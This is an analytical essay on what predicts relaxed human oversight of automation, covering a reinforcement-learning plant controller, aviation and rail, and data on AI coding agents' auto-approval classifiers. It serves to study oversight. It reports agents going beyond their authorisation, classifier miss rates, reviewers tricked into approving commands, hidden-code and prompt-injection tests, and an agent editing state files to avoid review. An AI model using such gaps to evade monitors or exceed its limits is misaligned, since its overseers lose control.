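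In 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR used a learned controller to run part of a distillation column in Japan for 35 days. Conventional control had not worked there because rain and snow could suddenly change the temperature, so experienced operators had set the valves by hand. The new controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The controller had to keep the liquid level and product quality within limits while using as much waste heat as possible.

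The companies handed over control in stages. They trained the controller on a simulator rather than on the production plant, as Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains. They then compared its choices with past plant data and asked veteran operators to judge its live recommendations. Next, operators entered its recommended values by hand, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. After that, the controller moved the two valves itself, with the plant's existing shutdown systems still in place. Yokogawa reports that operators basically only had to monitor it during the trial and that all the product met the required standard.

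The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller maintained the liquid level with 40% less steam than manual control and coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year. Several coordinated controllers of the same type now run equipment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Industry EMEA's *Aramco and Yokogawa Commission Autonomous AI Control Agents* reports savings of 5% in power and 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, a chemical that removes impurities from the gas.

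A year without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that failures happen less than about once every four months. That rate would be far too high if each failure could cause an explosion, so the separate shutdown system matters more to safety than the controller's record does. The record may also cover two versions of the model. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement presents the continued use of the same model after a maintenance shutdown as a sign of robustness, but its later article describes a new version starting work after the shutdown, in April 2022. If engineers changed the model, the 35 days before the shutdown are weaker evidence about the later version.

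This order of automation supports the calm-first view. Conventional controllers first took over the regular work, and people kept the parts that the weather disturbed until a controller could handle those too. Speed had little effect on the order, because operators had been setting these valves by hand for years.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial systems

In December 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (NSA, 2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work, with partners in five other countries.

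The guidance places predictive models mainly in the layers close to the equipment, and large language models in the business systems above them. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly. A human approver would usually be even slower, so this advice suits slow decisions better than fast ones. The agencies' other recommendations are more useful for fast control. They advise owners to set limits on safe behaviour and make sure the plant can fall back on conventional automation or manual control if the AI performs badly.

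*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) divides the work of running infrastructure into four kinds, partly by how much harm a mistake could do. Sharma and Pursiainen would let AI balance an electricity grid within milliseconds without anyone watching, because people are too slow. During steady operation, they think a person should be able to override the AI. Restoring service after a failure should require human approval, since a mistake could do great harm. In a crisis, people should set the goals and limits.

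They note that the EU's AI Act does not ban fully automatic operation of infrastructure but requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. They also cite a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. Yokogawa and JSR did much the same when they kept the column's existing shutdown systems.

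### Why start-up stays with people

Restoring service is similar to starting a plant, and people usually still do both. Speed does not explain this well. The start-up at Texas City took hours, and the written procedure limited the heating of the liquid returning to the tower to 28 °C an hour. Gas turbines in power stations start much faster, many reaching full power within half an hour, and their control systems run the whole sequence once an operator gives the command.

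INSYTE's dynamism scale doesn't help much either. As with the petrol engine and the court ruling, it would score a fast pressure loop, which machines took over first, higher than the slow and rare start-up of a tower.

Rarity is a better explanation, but not a complete one. The Texas City unit started 19 times in five years, and 19 automatic start-ups without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 15%. Writing software for a job that comes up four times a year may also cost more than it saves. But emergency shutdowns can be rarer still, and they are automated. A shutdown system takes the same few actions whatever has gone wrong, and engineers can test it by feeding it a false signal. It also moves the plant towards a safe state, while a start-up moves the plant out of one, through conditions that may depend on what the maintenance crew changed.

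The difficulty of observing the plant's state probably matters most. Engineers choose instruments for normal running, and conditions during start-up can be far outside the instruments' range. In December 2005, BP overfilled another tower while starting a unit at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, because a newly installed gauge had failed. The engineer Henry Kister, whose review of 900 distillation problems the CSB cites, concluded that faulty level measurement and control were the main causes of overfilling.

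A machine relying on the same gauges as the staff at Texas City would make the same mistakes. People can also send somebody to look, question the previous shift, or notice that two readings are inconsistent. The staff did none of this successfully, so leaving start-up to people does not make it safe.

Rarity and poor observation are hard to separate as obstacles to automation, because owners have less reason to buy good instruments for conditions that seldom occur. Gas turbines don't show which matters more, since many start often and also have good instruments. A better test would be a unit that starts once every few years but has reliable gauges over its whole range. If owners automated the start-up of such units, that would show that poor observation had been the main obstacle.

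## How well dynamism predicts oversight across the four industries

Each of the three views fits some tasks in the four industries, so single examples can't show which view predicts best. A fairer test is to rate every task on the same properties and see which properties go with less oversight, as the table does for twelve tasks, three from each industry. The ratings are illustrative judgements made for this comparison, and another rater could reasonably change several of them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts systems from several domains in a similar table.

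Speed is low if a person has plenty of time to respond, medium if they might be too late, and high if nobody could respond in time. The last three columns use INSYTE's scales from 0 to 5.

| Task | Speed | Predictability | Mistakes cheap to undo | Safe state | Dynamism | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding height in the cruise | Low | High | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | 1 |
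| Avoiding another aircraft | Medium | Medium | No | No | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Avoiding the ground in a fighter | High | High | No | No | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Checking a route at a junction | Low | High | Yes | Yes | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Driving on a closed metro line | Medium | High | No | Yes | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Driving on an open main line | Medium | Low | No | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Racing to trade at an outdated price | High | Low | Yes | Yes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
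| Selling a large holding in small orders | Low | Low | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Choosing a trading strategy | Low | Low | No | Yes | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Holding the level in a column | Low | High | Yes | Yes | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Shutting a plant down in an emergency | Medium | Medium | No | Yes | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Starting a unit after maintenance | Low | Medium | No | Yes | 4 | 1 | 0 |

### Reasons for the contestable ratings

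Avoiding another aircraft counts as medium speed because the warning time given in FAA slides, 15 to 35 seconds, is enough for a pilot who doesn't stop to diagnose the problem. An emergency shutdown also counts as medium speed because an overfilling column may leave minutes to act, while a pressure surge may leave only seconds.

All three trading tasks have low predictability because they depend on the same market. Emergency shutdown has medium predictability because designers foresee many faults but not all. Starting a unit is also medium because, although it follows a written procedure, maintenance may have changed the plant.

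A "yes" for cheap mistakes means that nearly all wrong actions are easy to undo. A needless climb is easy to undo, but a climb towards the other aircraft isn't. The fighter's automatic pull-up gets a "no" because it could cause a mid-air collision, according to Air Force Magazine. Single trades get a "yes", although Knight Capital's 4 million trades together were very expensive to undo. In trading, pausing is a safe state for a single firm, but the whole market suffers if every firm pauses.

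Choosing a strategy and starting a unit both score 4 for dynamism because the changes are slow and rare but can be very large. Selling a large holding also scores 4 because prices change constantly.

Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher level when two neighbouring levels seem to fit. The cruise and the two automated trading tasks therefore get a 1 rather than a 0 for independence from oversight, since staff monitor the machine but may not watch every moment. The fighter system gets a 3 because the air force can review each flight afterwards. Junction interlocking and emergency shutdown get a 4 because staff test them at intervals but don't watch them work.

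### The correlations

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tied tasks share the average of the ranks they occupy. With twelve tasks the average rank is 6.5, so if a and b are a task's ranks on the two properties, the correlation is:

sum of (a − 6.5)(b − 6.5) ÷ √[sum of (a − 6.5)² × sum of (b − 6.5)²]

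For predictability, the four low tasks occupy ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average, 2.5. The three medium tasks get 6 and the five high ones get 10. For independence from oversight, levels 0 to 4 get ranks of 2.5, 6, 8.5, 10 and 11.5. For each task, we multiply the two ranks' differences from the mean rank of 6.5. Junction interlocking has ranks of 10 and 11.5, so its product is 3.5 × 5 = 17.5. Emergency shutdown has ranks of 6 and 11.5, so its product is −0.5 × 5 = −2.5. The twelve products add up to 79.5, and the squared differences add up to 126 for predictability and 135 for independence. The correlation is 79.5 ÷ √(126 × 135), or 0.61.

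| Predictor | Correlation with independence from oversight | The same, with two doubtful ratings moved | Correlation with independence from intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Mistakes cheap to undo | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Speed | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Safe state | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| INSYTE dynamism | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Speed plus unpredictability | −0.35 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

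The calm-first view predicts a clearly negative correlation for dynamism, but the actual correlation is negative and close to zero. The view fits the results much better if "calm" means predictable.

The fast-first view predicts a positive correlation for speed, but the correlation is weak. Independence from intervention is a fairer outcome for testing this view, because the view implies that people will keep reviewing what they can no longer control, but speed's correlation with that outcome is still only 0.27. The consequences view gets some support from cheap mistakes and almost none from safe states. However, the table has no ratings for how much harm a mistake could do or how easily somebody could notice it, so it tests only part of that view.

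INSYTE's combined dynamism score predicts oversight far worse than predictability does, and about as badly as speed does. Adding speed to unpredictability, as some organisation theorists do, also predicts oversight less well than predictability alone. So the table supports rating speed and predictability separately, but mainly because speed adds so little.

Two of the ratings are especially doubtful. Emergencies are unexpected, so emergency shutdown could be rated low for predictability. The cruise could also get a 0 for independence from oversight, because EU rules require two pilots at the controls. With both changes, the correlation for predictability halves to 0.30, not far above the 0.22 for speed. But shutdown could instead be rated highly predictable, because one measurement triggers it and the response never changes. That change alone would raise the correlation to 0.75. Because the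 result depends so heavily on one or two ratings, it is weak evidence at most.

Comparing tasks only within an industry removes many legal and financial differences. Six pairs differ in predictability, and in five of them the more predictable task has less oversight. The task with less serious mistakes has less oversight in six of eight pairs, which is better than the overall correlation for seriousness suggests. The faster task has less oversight in five of nine pairs. The less dynamic task has less oversight in four of nine pairs and more in another four, so dynamism predicts no better than chance. Safe states can't be tested this way because no aviation task has one and every task in the other industries does.

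### Where predictability fails

For six tasks, the predictability rank and the oversight rank are more than three places apart.

Dynamism predicts oversight least well for emergency shutdown, which has much less oversight than the unpredictability of faults would suggest. Engineers can't foresee every fault, but they can write one response that suits nearly all of them. The need for oversight may therefore depend more on how predictable the right response is than on how predictable the environment is.

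The cruise phase of a flight has more oversight than we would expect from how predictable it is. But the obstacles EASA lists to flying it with one pilot, such as fatigue and incapacitation, are problems with the crew rather than the autopilot. Two pilots would probably stay even if the autopilot never failed, so the table overstates the oversight of this one simple task by counting all of their presence toward it.

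Avoiding another aircraft also has more oversight than expected. A US government booklet on SKYbrary says that pilots may decline an instruction from the collision-avoidance system if following it would endanger the flight or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Pilots may have information that the system lacks, since it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. But some pilots steered the wrong way when instructed to "adjust vertical speed", so the system's designers changed the instruction to "level off".

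Both automated trading tasks have less oversight than dynamism predicts for such an unpredictable market. Their mistakes are usually small and quick to reverse, which fits the consequences view. The prediction is further off for independence from intervention, because nobody approves each trade.

Starting up a unit has more oversight than its dynamism predicts. The table has no column for how well instruments show the state of the plant, which was probably the main difficulty at Texas City.

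### Two closer comparisons

Driving on a closed metro line and on an open main line have the same ratings for speed, the consequences of mistakes and safe states, but differ in predictability. Only the open line still has a driver watching. This comparison is better evidence than the overall correlation that predictability affects oversight, although the two kinds of railway also differ in age and cost.

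On fighter aircraft, the ground-avoidance system takes over with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, according to Air Force Magazine. Six earlier warning systems on the F-16 had not changed its accident rate, which is good evidence for the fast-first view's claim that a warning can be useless when time is short. But speed doesn't explain the delay in automating mid-air collision avoidance. In 2017 flight tests, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) showed that a system could avoid both the ground and other aircraft, also at the last instant. Several years later, the Air Force had not put it into service because it lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

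The missing link is a practical obstacle that could have delayed any system, however predictable its setting. But predictability helps explain why this system needs a link. A stored map can show where a mountain is, but another fighter may turn within a second, so the two aircraft have to exchange positions and agree on how to avoid each other.

### Limits of the comparison

With only twelve cases, a correlation as strong as 0.61 would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the tasks were independent and predictability had no connection with oversight. The table includes six predictors, so the probability that at least one would correlate this strongly by chance could be as high as about 20%.

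The tasks are also well known, partly because of famous successes and accidents, and choosing different ones could change the results. For example, pilots still decide whether to abort a take-off, although they may have only a second or two. Adding that decision as a thirteenth task, rated as high in speed and as having no independence from oversight, would reduce the correlation for speed from 0.15 to zero.

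The ratings are less trustworthy because whoever made them already knew the outcome. Anyone who knows that interlocking has worked unattended for over a century will find it easy to call a junction predictable. The ratings also describe settings that engineers have already changed. If the metro were rated low on predictability, as an unfenced line through a city might be, the correlation for predictability would fall to 0.48.

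Industries can also copy one another. Francis Galton raised this problem in 1888 about a comparison of customs across societies. Societies that had copied a custom were not separate evidence about its causes. The autopilot and the column controller both use feedback control, so treating them as separate cases may partly count the same invention twice.

### A better study

A better study would draw tasks at random from a broad list before anyone looked up how much oversight each one has. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) used a US government database of occupations and collected ratings of 844 tasks from workers and AI experts. In those ratings, occupations with routine tasks and easily verified results tended to need less human involvement, which fits both predictability and checkability as predictors. However, the ratings are opinions about how much human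 involvement AI agents need, not records of what anyone has allowed them to do. The study also included only computer-based work that people do at least monthly, which would exclude most plant start-ups and emergencies.

Several people would have to rate each task. Agreement among Shao and colleagues' experts was 0.54 on what AI can automate and 0.51 on how much human involvement a task needs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Workers and experts chose the same level of involvement for only 27% of tasks. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), eight AI models broadly agreed on which tasks were easier to automate but gave different scores, from 0.6 to 0.8 for the same reporting task, so ranks are safer than raw scores. AI models would be poor raters for a historical study, though, because their training data probably includes the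 outcomes.

The raters should see a description of each setting as it was before automation, drawn from old manuals and accident reports, with later developments removed. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) has a survey question that could be reused, in which workers can say that a task needs human involvement because it is "dynamic and requires adapting to changing circumstances". It would need to be split into separate questions about speed and predictability.

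Researchers who have not seen the ratings should record when a regulator first let a machine do each task without a person watching. Garmin Autoland shows why approval is a better outcome measure than use. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it was available on more than 15 aircraft models by October 2026, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. The study should count only the first approval, because the later ones cover much the same system.

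Tasks without an approval should stay in the study as "not yet", since dropping them would remove the work that people have kept. The study would need about 85 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Finding that many may be the hardest part, because tasks that share a regulator, a supplier or a control method are not fully independent.

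## Where oversight of AI agents has been relaxed so far

AI agents could supply many of the extra cases a better study needs, because they do many kinds of work and their developers can log each action. Most of the records so far come from those developers. They suggest that users give agents the most freedom where a mistake does little harm, whether conditions change slowly or quickly. But about half of the recorded work is programming, so the records provide limited evidence about dynamism.

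### Anthropic's study of agent use

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface for developers. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers did not read the calls themselves but had Claude assess what each one was for, how risky it was and whether a person was involved.

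Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 73% is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they didn't. However, some customers may review their agents' work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

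The study also covered whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. If so, experienced users have, in INSYTE's terms, relaxed their intervention more than their oversight. But interruptions are only rough evidence of careful watching. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also have set harder tasks that needed more correction.

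### Autonomy in calm and fast settings

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. The table shows seven of these clusters. Anthropic did not rate dynamism, so the descriptions of the settings are illustrative judgements.

| Work | Setting | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running | Live systems, with sudden faults | 8.0 | 1.1 |
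| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | Fast and unpredictable | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | Calm | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | Fast and unpredictable | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | Live systems, with sudden faults | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | Calm | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | Calm | 2.9 | 4.8 |

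The consequences view fits all seven clusters, because autonomy falls almost steadily as risk rises. Under the calm-first view, we would expect more autonomy with patient records than with cryptocurrency, but the score for patient records is lower. The fast-first view explains the cryptocurrency trading but not the meeting reminders, and it would predict the most autonomy in fire emergencies.

The most useful comparison is between checking live systems and deploying fixes to them, which differ by 3.2 points in autonomy. Both happen in much the same setting, so dynamism can't easily explain the difference. A status check changes nothing, but a bad fix can take a website down.

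The evidence for this pattern is limited in three ways. The clusters were chosen for high risk or high autonomy, so less extreme ones could fit the pattern less well. One model produced both the risk and autonomy scores, and its scores may reflect an assumption that risky work needs supervision. The autonomy score also measures how far an agent seemed to decide for itself rather than follow instructions, not whether anyone was watching it.

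Some of the actions may also have been simulated. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place. One cluster, planting hidden code to steal access keys, breaks the pattern with scores of 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, but Anthropic suspects many such actions were security tests.

### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing files. People who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely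 than commands.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others.

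*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. In 31 reports, which may overlap with those 80, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. Dating the end of human approval from an official announcement therefore puts it too late. Before Anthropic changed the default, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already started with permission checks off.

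The fast-first view does not easily explain this. Claude Code waited until the user answered, so the time window was never too short. Users ran out of attention and patience instead. Their time is expensive, and under the institutional version of the consequences view, the cost of a reviewer's time is one reason to withdraw the reviewer.

### Automatic checks by default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In October the company said it would extend this default to most Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), except in organisations that use settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy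 law. People in those organisations still approve actions unless they choose otherwise.

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

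The testers caught only six commands that the classifier had missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. A reviewer who behaved like these testers would therefore add almost nothing to the automatic check, and an invoice operator with such a reviewer would have to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate by about seven.

Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and the testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than people working on their own projects would. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

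The classifier looks weaker on subtler mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than its user had authorised. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The article also calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

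### Outside tests of the classifier

Auto mode has the most trouble with ambiguous instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 tasks in deploying and running software. The user's aim was clear in these tasks, but the limits on what the agent could touch were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded those limits. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the limits and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

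Ji and colleagues say their tasks were very different from ordinary use, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. They also tested the system in April, and Anthropic has since strengthened it. But they found a weakness in judging reversibility by the type of action. Auto mode allows file edits without review because programmers can usually undo them. When an agent lacked the normal tool for a clean-up job, however, it could edit the files that recorded the system's state, with much the same result as a command that the classifier would have reviewed.

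Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack its agents. The firm tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. Repeated attempts at the same attack are not independent, so the upper bound on the success rate should be based on 72 trials, which makes it about 4% rather than 0.4%. Even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance to these attacks than of the classifier's effectiveness.

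The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and asks for more independent confirmation that it resists hijacking. He worries, for example, that a project's instructions could tell the agent to download a tool that secretly steals data. Downloading tools is such a normal part of programming that a classifier may not flag it.

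### What people still review

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, lists what the classifier blocks and allows by default.

| Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Putting new software into live use | Editing files in the project folder |
| Deleting cloud storage in bulk | Installing components that the project already lists |
| Overwriting a repository's shared history | Adding ordinary changes to the project's repository |
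| Changing infrastructure that other people use | Reading web pages |
| Sending sensitive data outside the organisation | Deleting jobs that the agent itself created in that session |

The calm-first view can explain some of this list, because live systems change more than a project folder does. But it can't explain why the classifier blocks overwriting a repository's history or sending a secret to an outside address, since both can happen when nothing else is changing. The views disagree about calm but irreversible actions like these, and blocking them fits the consequences view. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

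Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and some of its customers keep similar checks. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed several of these customers for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks every action when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the agent send e-mails or chat messages on its own. E-mails are hard to take back, even though little changes while the agent is writing them.

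At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run experiments overnight to improve the scores of its driving software. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed changes for an engineer to review. Nuro does this for tasks with a clear measure of success, so the agent can get automatic feedback on its progress during the night. Anthropic chose these examples for publicity, but they are informative about the limits of autonomy, which a company promoting it has little reason to exaggerate.

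Surveys also suggest that developers care about consequences. In Wu and colleagues' study, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The practitioners' decisions about what to let an agent do depended on the action's risk and scope, whether the agent suited the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment in which it ran. The environment's influence could be a sign that dynamism matters, but it could also reflect concern about consequences, since an agent can do more damage on a live system than on a test machine.

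### Other developers and faster settings

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026, though as an option rather than the default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit files but can't reach the internet. A second agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask a person about the other three.

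Most of the autonomy here therefore comes from the sandbox. The engineers built a calm and harmless setting, so they needed the reviewer only for actions that reached outside it. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of invented test cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes tricked the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

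When Codex operates other applications on a computer, OpenAI still requires the user to approve access to each one. Hall reports on the news site 9to5Mac that the company at one point excluded its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 from automatic approval as a precaution. The stronger model got less freedom in the same setting, so dynamism alone does not determine how much freedom an agent gets.

Conditions change faster in cloud operations, the work of keeping online services running, than in ordinary coding. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI over the next one to three years. In 74% of answers, developers wanted AI to act only with a person's approval or to have even less autonomy. They accepted more autonomy for testing and security checks than for coding. There was no clear difference between coding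 and infrastructure work, which included monitoring, deployment and customer support. The answers therefore support neither the view that oversight can be relaxed first in calm settings nor the view that it can be relaxed first in fast-changing ones.

The developers accepted much less autonomy in design and planning, although this work is slow. Some said that design mistakes are hard to reverse, which fits the consequences view. But they also wanted to keep the tasks they enjoyed and identified with. This motive is unrelated to the setting or the consequences of a mistake, and it could keep people involved in work that machines do safely. The developers were also describing what they would accept, which may differ from what they allow once their employer installs the system.

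Anthropic's study found customer service AI agents sorting incoming requests with autonomy scores above 6. This fits the consequences view, because staff can forward a misdirected request, though companies also have a reason to answer impatient customers quickly. Cyber defence would be the best test of the fast-first view, because an intruder may copy data before an analyst has read the alert. The security clusters Anthropic describes involve attacks, and many were probably tests, so they don't show whether defenders let agents act alone.

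### What the concentration in coding cannot show

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute analysed 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. Programming also dominated here, accounting for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months. Most of these were for medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly.

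Counts of unsupervised actions can mislead about where oversight has been relaxed most, because they also depend on how much agents are used in each field. Suppose agents make 500,000 tool calls in programming and 10,000 in trading, and 20% of the programming calls and 90% of the trading calls are unsupervised. Programming would then have 100,000 unsupervised calls and trading only 9,000, even though oversight had been relaxed much further in trading. Anthropic acknowledges that counting calls also inflates programming's share, because one coding task can involve many small edits.

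Repositories are stable, and changes to them can be reversed and easily tested, but programming may also have come first because the people who build agents are programmers and made tools for their own work. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will follow the same path, and notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

Comparing tasks within programming doesn't solve the problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. But most of these activities happen at a similar pace, so pace could explain little of the variation in this survey even if it matters a lot in other settings.

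The survey and a small sample from Amplifying's *Coding Agents* both show that people give agents very different amounts of freedom in similar settings. The sample covers 230 changes by agents that project owners accepted in May and June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no recorded human reviewer. All the changes went into code repositories, but 87.5% of Cursor's had a recorded reviewer, compared with 33.3% of Claude Code's. Some owners may have read a change without leaving a formal review, and each agent's percentage is based on few cases. Even so, a gap that wide within one kind of setting must come largely from something other than dynamism, such as the habits of each agent's users or how each product prompts them for a review.

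## How dynamism could be used to widen AI agents' autonomy in stages

Organisations deploying agents now have to decide how closely to supervise them before better evidence is available. Two of the factors behind a dynamism score can inform that decision, though the score won't settle it. Speed determines whether a person could intervene in time, and the frequency of shifts determines how long a good record stays relevant. Neither measures how much harm a mistake would do, so organisations have to check that as well.

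Existing staging plans contain little about speed. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages in which an agent first gives advice, then shares the work with a person, then does limited tasks under human review, and finally acts alone within policies that people can audit. It moves up as it proves reliable. They illustrate this with an agent that answers customers' emails, but give no test data. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes "justified delegation", which means giving an agent more scope only with evidence that its authority is limited, somebody will notice failures, recovery is safe and people can control it.

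Cheng and colleagues' path to autonomy relies on human review, which would be a formality in tasks that move too fast for the reviewer to follow. For those tasks, the organisation can first run the agent in shadow mode, recording what it would have done, and then let it act alone within narrow limits that widen as results come in.

### The procedure

| Step | What to find out | Evidence behind the step |
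|---|---|---|
| Split the job into tasks | Which separate actions can the agent take? | Strong: oversight differs widely between tasks in one cockpit, plant or repository |
| Compare times | Could a person notice, understand and act within the time window? | Strong for very short windows: warnings did not reduce F-16 crashes, and nuclear regulators reserve the first half hour for machines |
| Estimate shifts | How long do test results stay valid? | Mostly arithmetic, with some support from the Yokohama accident |
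| Check the consequences | Can somebody undo a mistake cheaply, and is there a safe state? | Moderate: records of agent use fit this well, but the twelve-task comparison gave it little support |
| Choose an arrangement | Which form of oversight costs least, counting mistakes? | A judgement: nobody has tested the whole procedure |

For the second step, comparing a slow response with a short window is safer than comparing averages. If 95% of responses take less than 25 minutes and 95% of windows last more than 30, a person will be late at most 10% of the time. The response times should come from unannounced drills, some at night.

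| Arrangement | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Approval before action | Waiting costs less than the mistakes that a reviewer would prevent |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Waiting for approval costs too much, but a person can see a mistake begin and stop it before it does serious harm |
| Limits with later audit | Mistakes are cheap to undo, or automatic limits keep the total loss small |
| No deployment | A person would be too late, and neither limits nor the agent's record make its mistakes tolerable |

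Before giving up on an agent, the organisation should check whether it can slow the changes in the agent's environment or isolate that environment. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

### An agent that edits a code repository

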